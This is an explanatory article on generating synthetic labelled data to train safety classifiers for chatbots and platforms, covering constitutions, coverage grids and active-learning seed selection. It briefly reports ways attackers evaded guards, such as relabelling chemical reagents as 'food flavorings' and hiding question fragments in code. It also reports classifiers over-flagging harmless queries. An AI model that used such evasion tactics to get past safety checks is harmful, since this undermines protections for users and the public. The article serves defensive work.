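# Using language models to generate labelled data for safety classifiers

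## What safety classifiers are and why their training data is generated

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text as breaking or not breaking a safety policy, a set of written rules for what counts as a violation. The text may be a question typed into a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a post on a social network. Training a classifier usually takes thousands of correctly labelled examples. Real violations are scarce and labelling them is expensive, so many developers now have language models write the examples.

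A chatbot's safety classifier, which developers often call a guard model, can check prompts before they reach the language model or replies after the model writes them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that labels each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The application can then block the request, log it or pass it on for review. A classifier on the output catches harmful replies to prompts that looked innocent. But checking prompts and replies separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier guards by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The newer classifier in that paper labels the reply together with its prompt. Social platforms run classifiers on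 users' posts, and the score often determines whether software acts on a post automatically or sends it to a human reviewer.

### Why developers want a small model

A large language model can apply a written policy to a text with no special training, so the need for a separate small classifier is not obvious. It comes down mostly to money and time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the first. For platforms, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, put the price of a call to a frontier model at cents, against billions of moderation decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion decisions would cost $10 million. They also give 100 milliseconds as the longest a classifier can take if it is to filter posts in real time.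 (They quote under 200 milliseconds for their own 9-billion-parameter classifier, so even that one may miss the limit.)

Writing out reasons is a large part of the delay. *RealGuard* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons in text at 792 milliseconds per decision. A guard of the same size that reasons in its internal states instead took 57 milliseconds. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which outputs about three tokens, took 29 but was much less accurate on prompts.

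A small classifier can perform as well as a larger one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 300-million-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one at Apple. The small model scored slightly higher on both test sets, although both models did badly on one of them. The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had the best average score among the open guard models in its developers' comparison, which included models of up to 27 billion parameters.

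Developers also combine the two sizes. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a large one. False alarms from the small classifier are tolerable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The two-stage version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Its first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. At Google, Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash only when the probe's score was uncertain. The pair had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

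### Why real examples run short

Suppose 1 post in 200 breaks the policy. A developer who labels 1,000 random posts can expect about 5 violations, too few to train a classifier, and 995 harmless posts, most of them easy to classify. To collect 1,000 violations this way, the developer would have to label about 200,000 posts.

Many categories are rarer than 1 in 200. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At those rates, collecting 1,000 examples would take 2.5 million random prompts for self-harm and nearly 6 million for hateful threats. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026,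 and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. A platform of that size still hosts a great many violations, but finding and labelling them is expensive, and a developer with a new product has no traffic to search.

Labelling is slow partly because one person's judgement is not enough. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of guard models, Google paid for three human ratings of each text and took the majority. The work can also be distressing. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found that 24.4% had moderate-to-severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Symptoms of secondary trauma followed the same pattern, though a survey taken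 at one time cannot establish that the exposure caused either. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a similar burden on people who write harmful prompts by hand to test AI systems.

Privacy limits what developers can do with the examples they find. Markov and colleagues masked personal details in production texts before using them, and could not release the test set they drew from that traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Public datasets are a poor substitute. Models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer and the categories were different.

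Finally, policies change. A conventional classifier never receives the policy as input. It has to infer the rules from examples that people labelled under them, so a new rule means retraining, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Meta loosened its hate-speech rules in 2025 (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*), which presumably made some existing labels wrong. New kinds of abuse also make training data outdated, even when the rules stay the same. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) calls keeping ad classifiers up to date a significant challenge for that reason.

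A generator can write examples of a new category as soon as someone drafts the rule, and it can write as many violations as harmless texts. But nobody knows in advance whether its texts resemble real ones or whether their labels are correct.

### The vocabulary and the measures

The examples below imagine a health forum whose policy forbids selling prescription drugs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
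|---|---|---|
| Pool | The collection of unlabelled texts from which a developer picks seeds | 200,000 recent forum posts |
| Seed | An example that the developer shows to the generator as a starting point | "Spare painkillers, message me for prices" |
| Generator | The language model that writes new examples | A chat model with the instruction to write ten posts like the seed |
| Synthetic example | A text that a language model wrote for training or testing | "Clearing out my uncle's tablets, cash only" |
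| Learner | The classifier in training, whose uncertainty can guide the choice of seeds | A small model that gives the painkiller post a 0.52 probability of being a violation |
| Embedding | A list of numbers representing a text, so that similar texts lie close together | Two offers of pills get similar lists, and a post about running shoes gets a distant one |
| Cluster | A group of texts whose embeddings lie close together | Posts about the side effects of sleeping tablets |

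To illustrate the measures, suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are violations. The classifier flags 110 posts, of which 80 are violations and 30 are harmless. It misses the other 20 violations.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are violations | 80/110 = 0.73 |
| Recall | Share of violations that the classifier flags | 80/100 = 0.80 |
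| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.76 |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the classifier flags | 30/900 = 3.3% |
| False-negative rate | Share of violations that it misses, or 1 minus recall | 20/100 = 20% |
| Macro F1 | F1 for each class separately, then the plain average | (0.76 + 0.97)/2 = 0.87 |

Unlike plain accuracy, macro F1 gives the rare class the same weight as the common one. A classifier that never flags anything would get 900 of the 1,000 posts right, for an accuracy of 90%, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47. When Markov and colleagues audited their human labellers, agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because most texts were harmless, so they switched to F1 on chosen samples. For scale, the smaller HaloGuard averages a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% over seven public benchmarks. Precision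 in use also depends on how rare violations are in the traffic.

### The procedure in outline

The developer writes the policy and gathers a pool of texts. An embedding model turns each text into numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar texts. The developer then picks seeds from many clusters so that they vary, typically choosing texts that the classifier scores near 0.5. A language model writes variations on each seed, some meant to break the policy and others meant to stay within it. People, other models or both check whether each new text is labelled correctly. The developer trains the classifier on the texts that pass, tests it on separate examples, and uses the improved classifier to pick the next seeds.

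The order of these steps varies between projects. ShieldGemma's developers generated texts first and selected from them afterwards. They produced 120,000 synthetic examples and added 14,000 from an existing dataset of conversations. Then they embedded and clustered the collection and kept 15,000 texts from many clusters, mostly ones that an existing model was uncertain about. Only those went to human raters, and 10,500 of them became training data.

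A language model can write new texts, label existing ones or judge generated ones, and its mistakes have different consequences in each job. ServiceNow used an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and in-house models without safety training to write the unsafe content for *AprielGuard* (2025), its 8-billion-parameter guard model. If a model writes poorly, the classifier's training data will have gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a model that labels a daily sample of what Pinterest users viewed. Because those texts are real, the only risk is wrong labels. For AprielGuard, ServiceNow also used a model as judge, together with keyword checks, to remove cases where the writing model had refused or had produced something safe when asked for something unsafe. A model doesn't always write what it was told to write, so Ilin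 and colleagues treat all initial labels on generated texts as weak.

### Where the method came from

Selecting which examples to label is an older practice than generating them. Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples to label next, and researchers were applying it to text by 1994. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to moderation data in 2022. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples, and in each of three rounds they scored 500,000 production texts and sent about 2,000 for labelling. They chose some texts at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke some rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

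But active learning can only find examples that are already in the pool. For hateful threats, it raised the share of violations 22-fold, but only to 0.67%, or about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000. For categories where violations stayed this rare, the team showed existing violations to the language model GPT-3 and had it write more. They had also used GPT-3 at the start, when they had no self-harm examples, by filling templates with random details such as the narrator's age and the type of text. Performance fell, however, when they added generated texts in bulk with unchecked labels, using twice as many as their labelled examples.

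Researchers elsewhere were developing model-written data for other purposes. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to provoke harmful behaviour from another, and Self-Instruct (2023) had a model write instructions and answers for training, then filtered out bad ones. In *AART* (2023), Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues at Google set out a procedure for generating safety tests. A developer asks a model for lists of harmful topics, text formats and regions, trims the lists, and has the model write a prompt for each sampled combination. Of the 3,269 prompts in their demonstration, 38% named a listed dangerous activity and 41% a region, compared with 3% and 2% in a large set that people had written for Anthropic. The comparison favours AART because the keywords came from the demonstration's own scenario. Coverage of regions was also uneven, with five regions accounting for 53%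 of all mentions. AART was a way to make test sets, but a year later ShieldGemma's developers used it to make training data.

### Practice in 2026

Training sets have grown by two orders of magnitude since then. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026). These totals include both collected and generated text, and developers often do not publish the proportions. AprielGuard's developers, however, describe its training data as entirely synthetic. About 40% of its roughly 328,000 examples are unsafe, a balance that a random sample of traffic would not give. HaloGuard's developers built its corpus of 1.26 million prompts from a constitution, a plain-language policy that covers both permitted and forbidden content. They warn that freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform, which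 inflates test scores without improving performance on real traffic.

Instead of collecting labelled examples, developers can now give a reasoning model the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and in March 2026 the company published ready-made policies for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Developers can then change a rule by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning model is too slow and uses too much compute to run on everything. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of the total compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts the reasoning model should receive. Those classifiers still need labelled examples,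 and any violation they miss never reaches the reasoning model.

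## Choosing what generation starts from

A generator can start from a written policy alone, from the policy and a few examples, or from a large pool of real text. Anything the starting material leaves out will probably be missing from the training set too.

| Starting point | What the developer needs | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | A detailed list of forbidden and permitted content | Anything on the list, however rare | Anything the authors did not foresee, and the way real users write |
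| Policy and a few examples | The policy and about 10 to 30 unlabelled texts | The listed content, in the right format | Anything that neither the authors nor the generator thought of |
| Pool | Thousands of real texts and the right to use them | Topics and phrasing that are common on the platform | Violations that are very rare or have not happened yet |

### Turning a constitution into training data

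Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers started from a policy, called a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe a version meant to stop a chatbot from helping anyone make chemical weapons. Its constitution has a harmful part, which covers obtaining, producing and weaponizing the most dangerous chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale. The harmless part is much longer and includes everyday chemistry, such as baking and cleaning products, and ordinary requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. It also includes crimes like making a fake ID, because this classifier targeted only chemical weapons. A few harmless entries reuse wording from the harmful part on an innocent subject, such as scaling up production in agriculture, presumably to stop the classifier from relying on such phrases.

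The team turned the two parts into training data as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, writes queries that span the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
3. A language model with a filtering prompt removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Further steps multiply the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Some texts go through several of these changes.
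5. The team adds harmless queries and replies from a separate pool.

Each query has a provisional label because it comes from a known category. For an earlier prototype, the team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They left these out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisier.

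Because of the fifth step, even this method needs more than a policy. Its pool came from outside contractors rather than Anthropic's users, so a company with no user traffic could do the same. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still generating their training data this way, using a constitution on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

A constitution is also easy to correct. When an early classifier kept refusing some kind of harmless query, Sharma and colleagues could add that kind to the harmless part, generate examples of it and retrain. In preliminary experiments this reduced false positives. (Leaving out the harmless part's data altogether made the classifier much worse at catching attacks.)

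### Why smaller categories give better coverage

A language model given a broad instruction tends to write the same few obvious kinds of example. If a developer asks for 1,000 prompts about violence, most might be about shootings and bombs and very few about arson, and no one would notice without counting the prompts on each topic.

*HaloGuard 1.0* deals with this by dividing its constitution very finely. The constitution has 46 files, of which 29 describe harmful areas and 17 describe ordinary harmless content. The files are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, whereas earlier open guard models typically used 9 to 14 categories. Each subcategory has its own target number of examples, so the generator can't fill the violence quota with bombs, because arson has a separate quota, as does each kind of arson. The finished corpus averages about 430 records per subcategory, roughly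 160 of them in English.

For the arson category's entry on choosing and using an accelerant, the generator receives a short description of the forbidden behaviour and a list of words that both arsonists and innocent people use, such as "flammable liquid" and "ignition point". It also receives a list of the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily confuse with arson, including fire-investigation reports and campfire skills. Another reason to keep the units small is that a specific behaviour like choosing an accelerant has an obvious harmless counterpart, which a broad category like "violence" lacks. HaloGuard's developers generate the harmful behaviour and its harmless counterpart as a pair.

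The developers acknowledge that dividing categories finely has drawbacks. Some subcategories end up with few examples, the boundary between safe and unsafe may differ between neighbouring ones, and narrow labels are easier to get wrong. They add examples to the thin subcategories, and they reduce label noise by keeping the basic label to safe or unsafe and having a model check it. However, their case for small units rests mostly on argument, because they did not train a second guard on a coarser constitution to see how much worse it would be.

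Writing thousands of subcategories by hand is slow, but a model can draft them. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system called Simula that does this for datasets of any kind. A model takes an instruction, a sample of data or both, and proposes factors along which the texts could vary. A person or another model accepts or rejects each factor. The model then expands each accepted factor into a tree, level by level, to a depth that the user sets. For a dataset of stories about cats, one branch runs from "domestic" to "shorthair" to "British shorthair". More factors and deeper trees give the developer finer control over coverage. The model can still miss branches, so Simula has extra steps to look for them.

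### Adding a handful of examples

A company that wants to enforce one unusual rule may have the rule and a few sample conversations, but no time to write a constitution. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from only the rule and a few samples. One of its rules required a customer-service bot to send a specific redirect message if a user repeated or rephrased the same message three times.

A model first reads the rule and sample texts, then lists the dimensions along which cases could differ in ways that might affect the verdict. For this rule, one dimension could be how closely the messages resemble each other. The system removes overlapping dimensions, then asks the model for all the reasonable values of each remaining one, with a probability for each value. This technique, called verbalized sampling, produces less likely values as well as the one the model would usually give if asked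 for a single answer.

The system then picks a dimension, one of its values, and a label, each with equal probability, so about half the requests are for violations. A value that the model considered unlikely gets as many examples, on average, as a likely value of the same dimension. The generator receives the value and the label and writes a difficult case to match. For the repetition rule, one value was a message in which the user swaps a word for its opposite, which should not count as a repeat. The generator wrote a conversation about betting in which the user asks whether adding bets raises the payout, and then whether adding them lowers it. Other models debate whether each label is right, and the process continues until there are 1,000 examples.

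Coverage is still uneven when each dimension is equally likely to be chosen, because a value in a dimension with 5 values will get four times as many examples as a value in a dimension with 20. Each request also uses only one dimension, so particular combinations of values may not appear.

The sample texts mostly show the generator the right format and style. Mazza and Levi used 10 for each of two conversation rules, 20 for a task about health advice and 30 for one about plans written by AI agents. None of the samples needed labels. The 10 conversations covered arbitrary customer-service topics, so they did not have to contain violations either.

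BARRED also provides some of the measured evidence that HaloGuard lacks. When Mazza and Levi increased the number of values, accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Coverage of the test set also rose, but this result is less informative because a test case counted as covered if a model judged even one value relevant to it, so adding values was bound to increase coverage. Training on the generated examples raised the small model GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 52% to 96% on 158 test conversations for the repetition rule. But each of the four tasks was narrow. A policy on violence is much broader, so accuracy would presumably take many more values to level off.

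Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, provides a partial test of whether examples help when the list of categories is already detailed. Its developers first had 74 open models write pairs of risky and harmless texts from the definitions of 185 risks, with no examples. They then seeded a second round with one risky text per model and risk, where a valid one existed. They trained models on each round separately and on both together. For the largest model, the F1 score on user queries was 96.70% after training on the first round, 96.58% on the second and 96.95% on both. For the smallest, the scores were 94.55%, 93.20% and 94.88%.

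So the seeds added very little, and some of the gain from combining the rounds may come from having twice as much data. But models wrote the seeds, so the seeds couldn't add anything the models didn't already produce. The test queries came from a similar pipeline. On a separate test built from five public datasets, the largest model did slightly better with seeds (91.37%) than without (90.23%). These results don't show how much real examples would help.

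### Starting from a pool of real text

A developer with a running service can collect a pool of what people actually write, including their slang, their spelling mistakes and topics that no policy author would have thought to list. But even good selection can't find examples that aren't in the pool, as Markov and colleagues found with hateful threats. If one kind of violation occurs once in a million posts on the health forum, a pool of 200,000 posts has an 82% chance of containing no examples. A larger pool helps, but for violations that rare, having a model write examples is much cheaper.

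HaloGuard's developers gathered a pool of about 161,000 prompts from eleven sources to use as style examples. The largest source, the public safety dataset WildGuard, supplied 31% of them, and the smallest, a set of paired violent and innocent phrases, supplied less than 1%. If the developers had drawn prompts at random, nearly a third of the generated text would have imitated WildGuard. They instead sampled evenly across sources first and capped the weight of the large ones. With exactly equal shares, each source would supply about 9%, but a prompt from the smallest source would then be used about 39 times as often as one from WildGuard.

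They also filtered the pool before use, removing prompts with unfilled placeholders, comments about the text itself, low-quality writing and role-play jailbreaks. They took only the parts of public benchmarks intended for training, and kept anything that originated in a benchmark out of their final test set. Otherwise, the guard might have been tested on examples closely related to its training data.

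Even so, calling this a pool of real traffic would be an exaggeration. ToxicChat and a selection from WildChat, which consist of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots, make up only about 7% of the total. Much of the rest comes from safety benchmarks, which reflect their authors' ideas of what a harmful prompt looks like.

### What each approach gets wrong

Policy authors can only list what they foresee. HaloGuard's constitution covers requests for harmful help, so the guard scores a crude insult near zero because the insult doesn't ask for anything. That is reasonable for a chatbot but would be a serious gap on a social network. Even within the constitution's intended scope, its 2,940 subcategories were not enough, and the developers wrote extra examples by hand for failures it did not cover, such as harmless fiction that the guard kept flagging.

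Sometimes the constitution lists a topic but not the form a request about it takes. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces, hide the pieces in the functions of a computer program and ask the model to put them back together. Adding topics to the constitution would not have helped, because it already included this one.

Gaps in the harmless material lead to false alarms. Sharma and colleagues' classifier flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The researchers think the classifier was not capable enough to follow advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. But the harmless part of the constitution mostly covers household and school chemistry, so a shortage of advanced examples could also be part of the reason.

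A pool has the opposite weakness. It repeats whatever was common when someone collected it. Mazza and Levi found an extreme case in an existing test set of 112 faulty plans by AI agents, all of which had the same fault, a missing tag at the end. A generator seeded with those plans would probably have produced more plans with missing tags, and a classifier trained on them could have scored perfectly by checking for the tag. Mazza and Levi put the tags back and had a person introduce a variety of faults.

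### Combining the two

HaloGuard's constitution determines what each example is about and whether it is harmful. The generator also sees a prompt from the pool on a related topic and copies its length, tone and vocabulary. The pool doesn't affect the labels, so prompts from a benchmark that defines harm differently can't shift the boundary between harmful and harmless.

Using both the policy and real traffic seems a sensible default for developers who have them. A developer launching a new product has no traffic yet, so they have to start from the policy, and can add a few sample texts to get the format right. Once there is traffic, it is most useful for harmless examples and for style, because harmless posts are plentiful and generators are bad at guessing how people write. Traffic can also supply common violations, but rare ones still have to come from the policy.

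### Finding and filling empty cells

A developer can find what is missing by pairing each policy category with each style on a list and counting the examples of each pair. The table below shows these counts for 500 imaginary violations from the health forum.

| What the post offers | Plain offer | Slang or code words | Joke or story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover tablets | 140 | 35 | 4 |
| Imported pills | 90 | 22 | 0 |
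| Injections | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| An unlicensed online pharmacy | 160 | 16 | 0 |

Three cells are empty, and collecting another 500 violations from the same forum would add only about four to the whole last column. If the developer wants at least 40 examples in every cell, it is enough to generate 250 new ones for the nine cells that fall short. The developer names the cell in each request, for example a joke that offers imported pills. After checking the new texts, the developer counts again, because some will have failed the check or will belong in a different cell. Texts from a pool need an extra step, since a person or (usually) a model has to assign each one to a cell before the count.

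HaloGuard's developers build such a grid into the constitution. The accelerant entry lists three kinds of request (direct, role-play or hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, giving 27 cells for that one subcategory. The developers can count the examples in each cell and rerun generation for any cell that has too few. Some sensitive but harmless subcategories allow only direct requests for an overview, because a step-by-step version might no longer be harmless.

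Each cell needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and a grid that shows there are enough of them doesn't show whether they are any good. An early version of HaloGuard's data had translations of harmful prompts only, and the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless prompts too reduced the problem, but the smaller model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers' own figures don't support their explanation, which is a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 26.7% of the European data, yet the false-positive rate for European languages is 16.2%.

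A grid also can't reveal a row or column that nobody thought of. One check is to compare the categories with someone else's list. SingGuard-NSFA's developers compared theirs with three threat lists from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Their categories covered 8 of 10 items on one list, 8 of 17 on another and 6 of 10 on the third. The developers had excluded the missing items on purpose, mostly because a guard that reads one message at a time cannot detect them.

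Another check is to look for gaps in the texts themselves. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), from work at Apple, presents Amplio, a tool that helps people find empty regions of a text dataset. The user can then fill a gap by adding a concept to an existing text, interpolating between texts or giving a language model an instruction. In a study with 18 professional red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, the tool helped them write varied and relevant test prompts quickly. The study did not measure whether filling the gaps makes a classifier more accurate.

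## Rules for picking seeds from an unlabelled pool

A developer might want a few hundred seeds from a pool of 200,000 posts. Most of the rules for choosing them come from active learning, in which a person labels each chosen text. Seeds usually need those labels for generation too, because the developer has to tell the generator whether the variations should break the policy.

Some rules use the learner's uncertainty, some use the embeddings and some use both. In the table, n is the number of texts in the pool, k is the number of picks in one round, and p(c) is the learner's probability for class c. The compute listed for each rule excludes the embeddings, which a developer normally computes once.

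| Rule | What it picks | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any text, each with the same chance, k/n | Almost none |
| Entropy | The highest values of H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) | Scoring n texts and sorting them |
| Margin | The smallest gaps between the two highest p(c) | Scoring n texts and sorting them |
| Core-set | Repeatedly, the text farthest from its nearest chosen text | About k × n distances |
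| k-means | The text nearest the centre of each of k clusters | About k × n distances for each pass of the clustering |
| Uncertainty within clusters | The k/m highest values of H in each of m clusters | Scoring n texts, after clustering once |
| Cluster-Margin | Texts with small margins, drawn from their clusters in turn | About n log n steps, after clustering once |
| BADGE | Texts whose gradients are long and point in different directions | Scoring n texts, then about k × n distances |

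### Random choice and uncertainty

Random picks resemble the pool, so a developer can also use them to estimate how common violations are, but for the same reason few of them will be violations. The resulting classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on chance. *DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine selection rules on six text datasets, and with 32 labels, accuracy varied more from run to run under random choice than under any other rule.

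Entropy measures how evenly the learner spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, it is 1 bit when both have a probability of 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as the learner becomes sure. Entropy and margin always rank texts in the same order with two classes, but they can disagree with more. A text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the smallest possible margin, yet a text with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has higher entropy (1.57 bits against 1). Compared with margin, entropy therefore favours texts that could belong to any of several categories over texts caught between two.

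Labelling the texts a classifier is least certain about helps it find the boundary between classes. MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* illustrate this with points on a line, where the learner has to find where the class changes. Labelling the most uncertain point each time works like a binary search and finds the boundary in about 6 labels, while random labelling takes close to 100.

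Retraining a large model after every label takes too long, so developers choose seeds in batches. The texts in a batch that the model is least certain about are often nearly identical.

### A worked example

Suppose the health forum's pool has eleven posts and the developer can use only four as seeds. Cluster A has eight near-identical copies of "Spare tablets, anyone want them?", which could be an offer to sell or to give away. The learner gives each a violation probability of about 0.5. Cluster B has three posts that advertise injections in slang, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

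| Post | Violation probability | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Length of BADGE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight in A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.71 |
| First in B | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Second in B | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Third in B | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

Picking seeds by entropy alone uses all four labels on copies of A, so the developer learns about only one post. With five variations generated from each seed, the classifier would then receive 24 texts about spare tablets and none about injections. If the developer had retrained after the first label, the learner's entropy on the other seven copies would probably have been low.

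Taking the two most uncertain posts from each cluster gives two copies from A and the posts from B with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The average entropy of the picks falls from 1 bit to 0.90, but the seeds now cover a second subject.

Now suppose B is off-topic noise, such as three garbled adverts for football tickets that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Picking two texts per cluster would waste half the budget on adverts, and the generator would turn those two into ten more. If the posts in A were also eight different borderline cases instead of copies, entropy alone would have been the better rule. Clustering guarantees variety but does not show whether a cluster is relevant to the policy. A developer can limit the damage by reading a few texts from each cluster and dropping the clusters that are plainly noise.

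### Covering the pool without using uncertainty

Core-set selection ignores the learner's predictions and tries to leave no text far from a chosen one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, state the goal as choosing k texts, in addition to those already labelled, so as to minimise

max over i of (min over j of d(i, j)),

where i runs over the whole pool, j runs over the labelled and chosen texts, and d is the distance between their embeddings. The result is the covering radius, the distance from the worst-covered text to its nearest chosen one. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large pool, so developers usually add the worst-covered text, recalculate and repeat. The radius this gives is at most twice the best possible.

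Sener and Savarese also prove that the gap between a model's average loss on the chosen examples and on the whole pool is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. Under this bound, a new label helps only if it reduces the radius. The proof assumes that the model fits the chosen examples perfectly and that nearby texts tend to have the same label. The second assumption is doubtful for safety policies, since changing one word can turn a permitted post into a violation.

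In the worked example, core-set would take one post from A and probably all three from B, because B's posts differ more from one another than the copies in A do. If B is noise, three of the four picks are wasted. The rule typically fails this way, because the text farthest from everything else in a real pool is often a corrupted message or a page of computer code. Sener and Savarese offer a version that is allowed to leave a set number of outliers uncovered.

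With k-means, the developer sets the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between texts and their centres. The developer can then take the text nearest each centre, or several texts from each cluster.

These picks are less affected by outliers than core-set's, but they tend to be typical, easy cases. The algorithm also assigns every text to a cluster, even texts that fit none. Guo and colleagues instead use a density-based method, HDBSCAN*, which finds the number of clusters itself and leaves isolated texts out.

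Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, replace distance from the centre with typicality, which is 1 divided by a text's average distance to its nearest neighbours (they use 20), so texts in crowded parts of the pool have high typicality. Their method, TypiClust, divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled texts after the new picks. With 150 labelled texts and 100 to pick, that makes 250 clusters, at least 100 of which must contain no labelled text. TypiClust takes the 100 largest clusters without a labelled text and picks the most typical text from each.

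### Combining clusters with uncertainty

The simplest combination is to take the most uncertain texts from each cluster, as in the worked example. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) used this method to choose Reddit posts as seeds. With m clusters and a budget of N, each cluster supplies N/m texts. A cluster of noise therefore gets the same share as a cluster of borderline sales offers, and a large, varied cluster gets no more than a small one.

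Cluster-Margin does not guarantee every cluster a share. Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Active Learning at Scale*, designed it for batches of 100,000 to a million examples, and ShieldGemma's developers later used it to choose texts for human labelling. It works as follows:

1. Label some random texts, train the learner on them and use its last hidden layer to embed the whole pool.
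2. Cluster the pool once, by repeatedly merging the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their texts, until that distance exceeds a threshold.
3. In each round, take the texts with the smallest margins, usually more of them than the budget allows.
4. Sort the clusters that contain these texts from smallest to largest.
5. Draw one text at random from each cluster in that order, then start again with the smallest cluster that has any left, until the batch is full.
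6. Label the batch, retrain the learner and return to step 3.

Starting with small clusters favours texts from sparse parts of the pool. The size of the set in step 3 strongly affects which texts are picked. In the worked example, keeping the ten smallest margins leaves all of A and the posts at 0.7 and 0.8. Drawing from the clusters in turn then gives two posts from each, the same result as before. If the developer keeps only eight, all of them come from A and the clustering has no effect.

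The clustering is slow, at about n² log n steps, but it happens only once. Citovsky and colleagues also describe a shortcut that clusters only the first random sample and assigns every other text to one of those clusters, and they observed no loss in performance. Each later round takes only about n log n steps. For a pool of 200,000 and a batch of 1,000, that is about 3.5 million steps, whereas core-set and BADGE need about 200 million distances.

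BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combines the two aims in a single list of numbers for each text. Training changes a model along the gradient of its loss, so a text with a long gradient would change the model a lot. The gradient depends on the correct label, which nobody has yet. BADGE therefore calculates it as if the learner's own prediction were correct, and only for the last layer. The part of the gradient for class c is

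g(c) = (p(c) − t(c)) × z,

where z is the text's representation in the last hidden layer, and t(c) is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. With two classes and z of length 1, the whole gradient has a length of √2 times the probability of the less likely class. That gives the values in the last column of the table. An uncertain text has a long gradient, while texts with different content have gradients that point in different directions.

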